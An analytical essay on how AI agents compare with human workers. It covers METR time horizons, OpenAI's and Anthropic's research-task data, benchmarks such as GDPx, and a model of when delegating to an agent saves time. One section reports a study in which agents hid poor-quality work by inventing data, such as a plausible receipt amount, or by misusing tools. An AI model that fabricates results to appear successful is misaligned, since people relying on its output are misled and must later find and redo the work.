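AI agents still take an early lead over people and then see weaker returns, even though the original scores are out of date. METR measures this pattern in money with the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder describes as the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only on smaller budgets. On the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model quickly, the six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The contest's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle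 go into the project, but found many of them unoriginal.

The human cost in that comparison is very uncertain because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and on estimates by Opus 4.6. The figure includes failed attempts, which took up most of the contributors' time, whereas the task lengths used to calculate the time horizon do not. The agents also started from a version that people had already improved 78 times, so the easy gains were already gone.

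Newer agents keep improving for days. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, by the AI developer Prime Intellect, compares 153 unassisted runs by 18 models on a version of the contest about the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. It measures how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record each model closed. The 24-hour shares in the table are calculated from its published scores.

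| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by best result | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |

Fable 5 made as much progress in the following week as it had on the first day. Its returns diminished, but they would for a person too, since each record is harder to beat than the last. None of the four models matched the human record. The comparison doesn't include how long people took to set that record, so it can't show whether Fable 5 falls further behind them over time.

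On other tasks, agents given many hours to work already surpass experts' solutions. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, with up to 12 hours to improve each working program before a hidden test. This kind of work suits agents best because a program that already runs gives feedback on every change. The test also compared the agent with a fixed solution, not with an expert who had another 12 hours.

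A rougher check counts tokens instead of hours. A commenter on *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* assumed that people think at 20 tokens per second, so that 100,000 tokens take about 83 minutes, and drew the resulting human line by hand on a METR chart. The models made no progress at first, then advanced about as fast as the human line or faster, and then slowed down far more than people would. The conversion rate is a guess, but the slowdown resembles the *RE-Bench* result.

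### Differences between kinds of work

METR compared models across nine benchmarks and found that their horizons differed widely from one benchmark to another. A sped-up person should have about the same horizon in programming as in arranging meetings on a website, because an hour of either is the same amount of work for a person.

For most of the benchmarks, only overall scores were public. METR therefore assumed the slope was the same as on its own software tasks and looked for the horizon that would produce the observed score. On METR's own tasks, this estimate was usually within 25% of the horizon from the full method, and always within a factor of two. The error can be larger when the horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length.

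The best models of early 2025 had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes on software, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use, where an agent reads a screen and moves a mouse. At a factor of 50, a model with a 100-minute horizon in programming would have one of only two minutes in visual computer use. This helps to explain why, as Kwa and colleagues noted in March 2025, models with impressive test results still couldn't reliably do fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance.

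Much of the gap seems to have come from perception. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page as text, so clicking doesn't explain the whole gap. Horizons on computer-use tasks were growing at about the same rate as those on software tasks, but were roughly two years behind. The 2025 gap is a poor estimate of the gap for current models because they are much better at using computers. But if the lag stayed at two years, the ratio between the horizons would still be large.

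Other domains differ in their rate of progress, or don't fit the measure at all:

| Kind of work | What METR found |
|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (mock AIME) | horizon doubled about every 3 months |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | horizon doubled about every 20 months |
| Video understanding (Video-MME) | Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82% on clips under 2 minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes |
| Freelance programming (SWE-Lancer) | o1's success had no significant link with the price of a job |

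The video result is partly due to how task length was measured. A person can skip through an hour-long video to answer a question, so the video's length is a poor measure of how long the task takes even a human. The freelance result is harder to explain, because the price of a job should reflect the hours it takes and the work resembles METR's own software tasks. METR still did not explain the result in a note published nine months after the original paper. Models lag further behind on physical work. In the same note, METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

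METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Its comparison covered few of the skills required for management and nursing, which it describes as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Benchmarks also tend to favour models. Benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and designers often choose tasks they think models will be able to do within a year or two.

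Judgement may be another weak area. METR's (2026) summary of its predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 describes five tasks that it ran over ten business days to assess how the model might affect AI research. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, whose result a program can measure. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tested reasoning about conceptual arguments, for which no such measurement exists. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

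In its November update, METR tested public models on both kinds of task. According to Newsroom America, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America does not report how many evaluations designed by people were considered useful, so this result is weaker evidence of a difference. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on the Princeton reliability study, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

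### How agents do the work

If a model were a sped-up person, a slowed-down recording of its work would look like a recording of a person's work. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared recordings of people and agents doing the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They reduced the recorded computer activity of both to sequences of steps.

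The agents went through many of the same stages as people, but they wrote programs for almost everything, even visual tasks such as design. People mostly worked in ordinary applications and looked at the result as they went. An agent that writes code to draw a company logo may never look at the logo, so it can miss a flaw that a designer would notice at once.

The agents took 88% less time than people, making them about eight and a half times as fast, and cost 90 to 96% less. But their work was worse, and they sometimes hid this by making up data or misusing advanced tools. For example, an agent that can't read a scanned receipt might enter a plausible amount and carry on. A hurried employee might do that too, but a manager would usually expect haste to cause omissions and typing errors, which are easier to spot than an invented figure.

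Some of the speed advantage therefore comes from work that someone would have to redo. These were agents from 2025, and the quality gap has probably narrowed since. The difference in method could last longer, because writing a program is often the quickest way for a model to do a task. It can also be the better method, as it is for converting 10,000 records. But it means that the parts of a job that are quick and easy for people may not be quick and easy for an agent.

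### A forgetful worker and a changing team

Agents also differ from people in what they remember. A comparable person would be a programmer who works ten times as fast as other people but forgets everything at the end of each session and starts the next with only her notes.

Suppose each session covers what an ordinary person does in eight hours, and reading up on earlier work takes a tenth of the time that work took. In the first session, she completes eight hours' worth of new work. Once 40 hours of work are behind her, half of every session goes on reading. After n sessions she has completed

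80 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

hours of work. She passes 40 hours in the seventh session, which is impressive, since seven sessions take her less than six hours on the clock. Reaching 72 hours takes 22 sessions. She never gets beyond 80, because at that point reading the notes would fill the whole session.

Her speed doesn't affect this limit. If she worked twice as fast, she would only reach the same 80 hours sooner. The limit would rise to 400 hours if reading her notes took a fiftieth of the time the original work took, or if her session were five times as long. Splitting the project would help most. If she could finish one part, test it and then use it without remembering how it worked, she would not need to read about it again.

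Ryan Greenblatt compares AI models to a team in which each person is replaced after a week. Many people can work at once, and each has a week to learn about one part of the project, but no one stays long enough to understand the whole. Such a team could build a very large program if a good set of tests defined what each part had to do. It would struggle to redesign the program, because that would require knowing why earlier members had made their choices.

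For the team, a project's total length matters less than the longest stretch of connected work left after dividing the project as well as possible. For METR's thousand separate maths problems, that stretch is only one hour. A horizon measured by that stretch, called a decomposed horizon, would be much shorter than the total length for a compiler with thorough tests. The two might be almost equal for the payment program, where each finding changes where to look next. An agent could therefore complete a year-long project that divides well and still fail at a two-week investigation.

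Greenblatt's own projects resemble the changing team, since his agents did best where tests could guide them and worst where the work required understanding the whole system. The comparison to a forgetful programmer illustrates how much a model's performance depends on what carries over between sessions. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a scaffold that preserves its reasoning.

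Neither comparison covers every failure, because both involve ordinary people whose only handicap is a lack of memory or continuity. Such people would not have trouble clicking on a button, and they would not need a week's memory for a two-hour task. Yet GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its two-hour horizon. Memory may explain why agents do badly on some very long projects, but gaps in ability are a more likely explanation for many failures on shorter ones.

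### Where the comparison is good enough

Treating a model as a sped-up human works best for tracking progress over time. Some factors, such as using newcomers to set task lengths, make every model look better than it is, but they cancel out when one model's horizon is divided by another's.

The view is also a reasonable guide for planning self-contained software work with good tests, if the user knows how fast the agent is and how often it succeeds on similar tasks. Even for this work, a contractor is a better comparison than an experienced employee. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, so a forecast about month-long projects applies the comparison to work far longer than METR tested.

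Treating a model as a sped-up human works badly for estimating how much human labour remains. METR points out in its note that doubling a horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Suppose a better agent needs help five times during a project instead of ten, but each problem now takes a person 20 minutes to sort out instead of 12. The person's total time falls only from 2 hours to 1 hour 40 minutes. AI can also speed up work without replacing anyone for long stretches. Mowshowitz quotes METR's finding that AI was helping Anthropic mainly by assisting people, with fully autonomous work contributing less.

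Long-range forecasts are the most vulnerable to error. Some forecasters argue that the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete must eventually steepen, because a system as capable as people in every respect could complete tasks of any length. According to METR's note, changing the parameter that controls this steepening in the AI Futures Project's model can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for estimating that parameter.

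The meaning of a very long horizon is also unsettled, because most projects that take people months involve other people. A system with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to finish a three-year project alone. According to METR's note, there is no right answer, because its original tasks were self-contained and included no extended interaction with a person.

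## Which limit shows in real work

OpenAI's agents, working alone, fail at more than half of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Yet METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. These findings can both be right, because a researcher who can spot a failure in minutes saves time even with an agent that fails often, and Anthropic's gains come mainly from people and agents working together.

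### How OpenAI counted successes

In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often coding agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes and points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better, because it tends to exclude work that depends on judgement. Researchers can easily tell whether a program runs, but they may disagree about whether a plan for next month's experiments is sensible.

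Success rates generally rose from January to July. But in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once. OpenAI's November update gives the rates at which agents completed tasks on their own:

| Estimated task length | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI also changed its method between the two posts, so their figures don't form one series, but they can be combined for a rough estimate. If more than half of the successes on the longer tasks still needed help in October, agents with occasional help would complete at least 70% of those tasks, twice as many as agents alone.

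Success fell more slowly with length than a constant risk per minute would predict. Tasks in the longer band take about twice as long as those in the shorter band, so the 46% success rate in the shorter band would imply about 21% in the longer one, but the actual rate was 35%. METR's benchmark results show the same pattern.

The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. The table also includes two figures, for technical questions and for building environments, from a Russian summary of the update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

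| Activity | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Task length could still explain some of this spread, since monitoring a training run may take a person less time than rewriting a serving system. But launching and monitoring a run require knowledge of the same training software, and their success rates differ by more than a factor of two.

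### Naam's sixteen minutes

The results look much worse at a stricter standard. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time in real work is about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that the company published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

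Naam compares these lengths with what benchmarks suggest for models of the same general ability. The benchmark length is 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. He concludes that the well-known charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

His benchmark figure of about nine hours for the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents is an extrapolation, but a fairly reasonable one. The longest 80% horizon METR had published by May was about four hours. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is between a tenth and a fifth of that, as it is for Claude Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would be four to eight hours. The gap at OpenAI would then be 15 to 30 times instead of 33.

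The size of the gap depends much more on whose working time is used to measure task length. METR times people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own software. Naam acknowledges this difference and puts it at up to tenfold. Naam is right that the gap is more than "a mere ten-fold", but a tenfold correction would shrink it at OpenAI from 33 times to about 3.3. The remaining gap is less than two doublings, or roughly six months of progress at the rate reported for METR's latest horizons.

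Whether the correction applies depends on whose time the classifier estimated. If it estimated the time for an OpenAI researcher who knows the code, the lengths are too short by METR's standard and the correction is right. The lengths are already comparable to METR's, and nearly the whole gap is real, if the estimate was for a competent newcomer. In its September post, OpenAI describes the figure only as the estimated time a human would take.

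Some failures also have little to do with the agent, as when a researcher asks for something ambiguous or impossible, or a tool breaks. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes on workable requests. If one request in ten can't succeed, the agent must complete 89% of the workable ones to reach 80% overall. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, it does so only for tasks of 15 minutes or less. This halves the 80% horizon but reduces the 50% horizon only to 1 hour 36 minutes. If one request in five can't succeed, the agent doesn't reach 80% at any task length.

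Naam therefore adjusted OpenAI's figures for unclear or unsolvable requests and for tool errors, which raised the 80% length to 16 minutes. He describes only the OpenAI number as adjusted, so the 41-fold gap at Google may include failures that he removed at OpenAI. Removing them makes sense for measuring what an agent can do when it understands the request, but less so for deciding how much work to hand over, because real requests are often unclear and a good colleague would ask what the researcher meant. Lee points out that people at work may not know at first which task needs doing, and that the goal may change along the way.

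People also change what they delegate as agents improve. Suppose an agent completes 40% of routine tasks and 10% of hard tasks of the same length. Researchers give it only routine tasks, so its recorded success rate is 40%. A better agent completes 60% and 20%, and researchers now give it equal numbers of both. Its recorded rate is still 40%, although it is better at both kinds of task.

OpenAI warns that such shifts may have affected its figures, and its customer data suggest that the shifts are common. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* estimates that by May 2026 about 70% of individual users of Codex, its coding agent, had asked for something that would take a person more than an hour. The share asking for more than eight hours of work had grown fastest, from a low base. Researchers may also keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would raise the success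 rates and make them a poor guide to how agents would do on all of a researcher's work.

Naam finds that the 80% length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. This claim is harder to judge than the gap itself, because the four percentages in OpenAI's November summary are consistent with very different rates of growth. The table shows logistic curves fitted to those percentages, with each band of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint.

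| Curves for March and October | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each month has its own slope | 51 min → 2 h 13 min | 13 min → 16 min |
| Both months share a slope | 37 min → 2 h 30 min | 7 min → 28 min |

The 80% horizon hardly moves in seven months if the slopes are separate, but a shared slope makes both horizons quadruple. That means doubling about every 3.5 months, close to the latest reported rate for METR's horizons. Two bands that start at two hours can't determine where success crosses 80%, because that happens on much shorter tasks. Success rates on tasks of less than an hour would settle where the crossing is, provided that the share of unworkable requests stayed the same.

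At 50% success, the comparison casts less doubt on the benchmarks. A 50% horizon of 2 to 2.5 hours in real research is 16 to 20 times shorter than the roughly 40 hours reported for the best public models on METR's tasks. That ratio is at or slightly above the top of the range METR found between newcomers and maintainers. So Naam is right that nobody should use METR's chart to decide how long a task to leave to an agent unsupervised, but his evidence that the chart is also wrong about the speed of progress is much weaker.

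### Work that depends on judgement

Some short tasks are still hard for agents. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November update, according to Newsroom America. This task doesn't require hundreds of dependent actions or waiting for an experiment, so accumulated errors and lack of time are unlikely explanations. The models were apparently worse at weighing the arguments.

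METR's staff found none of the models' attempts at designing an evaluation useful. This task takes longer, and slips could spoil it. But an agent could also write a clear specification, working code and a correct scoring program for a test that measures something nobody needs to know. Better execution at every step would not fix that. More attempts would help only if someone could pick out a good design, and the scoring results suggest that the models themselves may be poor at this.

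OpenAI's researchers describe a similar weakness. They told the company that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people. Staff who worked on safety and on post-training, the later stages of training, credited people with all the main ideas, though models helped carry them out. Some staff who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage, had developed solutions jointly with Codex, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the text that agents wrote for OpenAI's researchers, perhaps because agents plan badly or because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

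In other professions, AI agents have much lower success rates on a new test. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* describes GDPx, which SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, published on 2 November 2026. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. The tasks take place in realistic settings, so in finance, for example, an agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files.

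| Model | Tasks completed | Average cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 | $428 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | $149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | $562 |

The last column shows the cost divided by the success rate. It excludes the cost of finding the few good results among the bad ones.

Each agent had up to eight hours of wall-clock time per task. This limit doesn't measure task length, so a score of 12% isn't a success rate on eight-hour tasks in METR's sense. The score also doesn't show how many agents ran out of time.

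The choice of tasks probably pushed the scores down. Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks, and these firms benefit from finding work that current models can't do. SemiAnalysis picked fields where it expects AI to generate the most revenue and excluded government, real estate and insurance. The 12% figure therefore doesn't estimate how much office work agents can do.

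SemiAnalysis believes safety filters also lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Astra moves into first place when cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks are excluded. Gemini 4 Carbon leads in biology, which the firm attributes to its looser filters. An agent that refuses a biology task fails it, but that failure is not evidence of how accurate, fast or skilled the agent is.

Filters probably don't explain the results in law, where every model scored zero, or in finance, where only Carbon scored above zero. Such uniform failure suggests that the models lack something the tasks require, unless the tasks are faulty or the scoring is too strict.

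Agents also miss things in everyday tasks that most people would consider obvious. ShellBench tests them on personal chores involving emails, calendars, receipts and chats. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the best score but completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three identical runs. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time, which is too often to be an occasional slip. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time, which could easily be careless execution.

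### Anthropic's faster progress

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four researchers worked there over 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

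METR's main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence, METR estimated about twice the earlier rate for well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

The result depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across METR's alternative methods. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR suggests that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which could explain the difference.

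METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would produce a speed-up of roughly 1.7 times, compared with 1.9 times in total. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but says that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

Naam, however, attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. Their finding and METR's are partly compatible, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without speeding up the growth of its training compute.

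METR acknowledges several of these problems. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's report, lists reasons why the estimate could be too high, including causes other than AI, unusually slow early growth at Anthropic, and an index that concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. METR is less sure how the acceleration affects broader, ill-defined work. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further.

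Outsiders can't resolve these questions because of Anthropic's redactions. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). According to Mother Jones, one sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

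People with access to the same evidence can still judge it differently. In the companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. Its frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch index. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the industry since late 2024, although OpenAI's agents now do far more work. The two rates cover different periods and companies, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's doubling applies everywhere.

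### How unreliable agents can speed up research

A researcher doesn't need an agent to be right most of the time, only to be right often enough to repay the time she spends on it. Let L be the time she would need for a task herself, c the time she spends giving instructions and checking the result, and s the agent's success rate. If she does the task herself whenever the agent fails, her expected time is

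H = c + (1 − s) × L

She saves time if s is greater than c/L. If instructions and checking take her half an hour, a three-hour task is worth delegating at any success rate above 17%, and a six-hour task at any rate above about 8%. An agent can therefore be useful on tasks where it usually fails. The required success rate falls as tasks get longer, provided checking doesn't take more time too.

Correcting the agent saves more than starting over. The table uses OpenAI's October success rates and assumes the researcher spends 20 minutes trying to correct each failure and succeeds half the time. Otherwise, she does the whole task herself.

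| Way of working | Her time on a 3-hour task | Her time on a 6-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Does it herself | 180 min | 360 min |
| Delegates, redoes every failure | 127 min | 264 min |
| Delegates, corrects half the failures | 89 min | 160 min |

By correcting the agent's work, she finishes both kinds of task about twice as fast, although the agent alone fails at most of them. The correction times are invented, but the result fits the account Anthropic's staff gave METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people.

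The agent's speed matters here in a way that its success rate doesn't measure. A fast agent returns a bad result while the researcher still remembers the problem, and she can work on something else in the meantime. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Each day, the company's agents worked a total of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher, up from 0.5 earlier. With that many agents running, the researcher's attention becomes the main limit.

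Some research tasks don't have to succeed. If a researcher can brief and check 16 agents in an eight-hour day, each on a different three-hour experiment, and 46% succeed, she ends the day with about 22 hours' worth of completed work. She can drop the failed experiments if none of them was essential. An engineer repairing a payment program can't drop a failed repair, because customers will keep being charged twice until somebody fixes the fault.

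Unnoticed errors reduce the gain from delegation, and in this kind of work they are worse than obvious failures. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct. Suppose one delegated task in 20 contains a hidden error that later takes ten hours to correct. That adds an average of 30 minutes per task, and the speed-up on three-hour tasks falls from 2 times to 1.5 times.

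Large gains on individual tasks also shrink across a whole company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such self-reports are unreliable. But even if the twelvefold gain were real, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of only 2 times if it applied to 55% of the work and the rest went no faster.

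### Errors, speed and judgement in these data

Success rates alone rarely show why an agent failed, but some of these figures give clues. When a brief human intervention rescues a long task, the agent must have been able to do most of the remaining work. It may have needed help because it didn't notice its own error, or because it lacked a fact or decision that only the researcher could supply. OpenAI's count of interventions includes both kinds. Hidden mistakes in finished work are clearer cases of failed execution, because the agent neither avoided nor repaired them.

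Lack of time probably explains few of the individual failures at OpenAI, where agents can run for many hours and researchers often start several at once. It could explain more of the failures in GDPx, which has an eight-hour limit. Speed matters more for the pace of research as a whole. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and it says that computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. METR's finding that Anthropic faces no serious bottleneck covers only the next 12 months, and METR isn't confident in it because it changed its mind several times as it received more information.

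A lack of judgement most likely explains the useless evaluation designs and the poorly scored arguments. It may also contribute to failures in ambiguous research tasks, where an agent can misread the request and make no other mistake. People currently supply much of this judgement by choosing the experiments and rejecting bad results, so large gains in research speed don't show that agents have it. In *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, an OpenAI pre-training researcher claims to judge better than the agents which ideas deserve attention, but is not at all sure that this will last.
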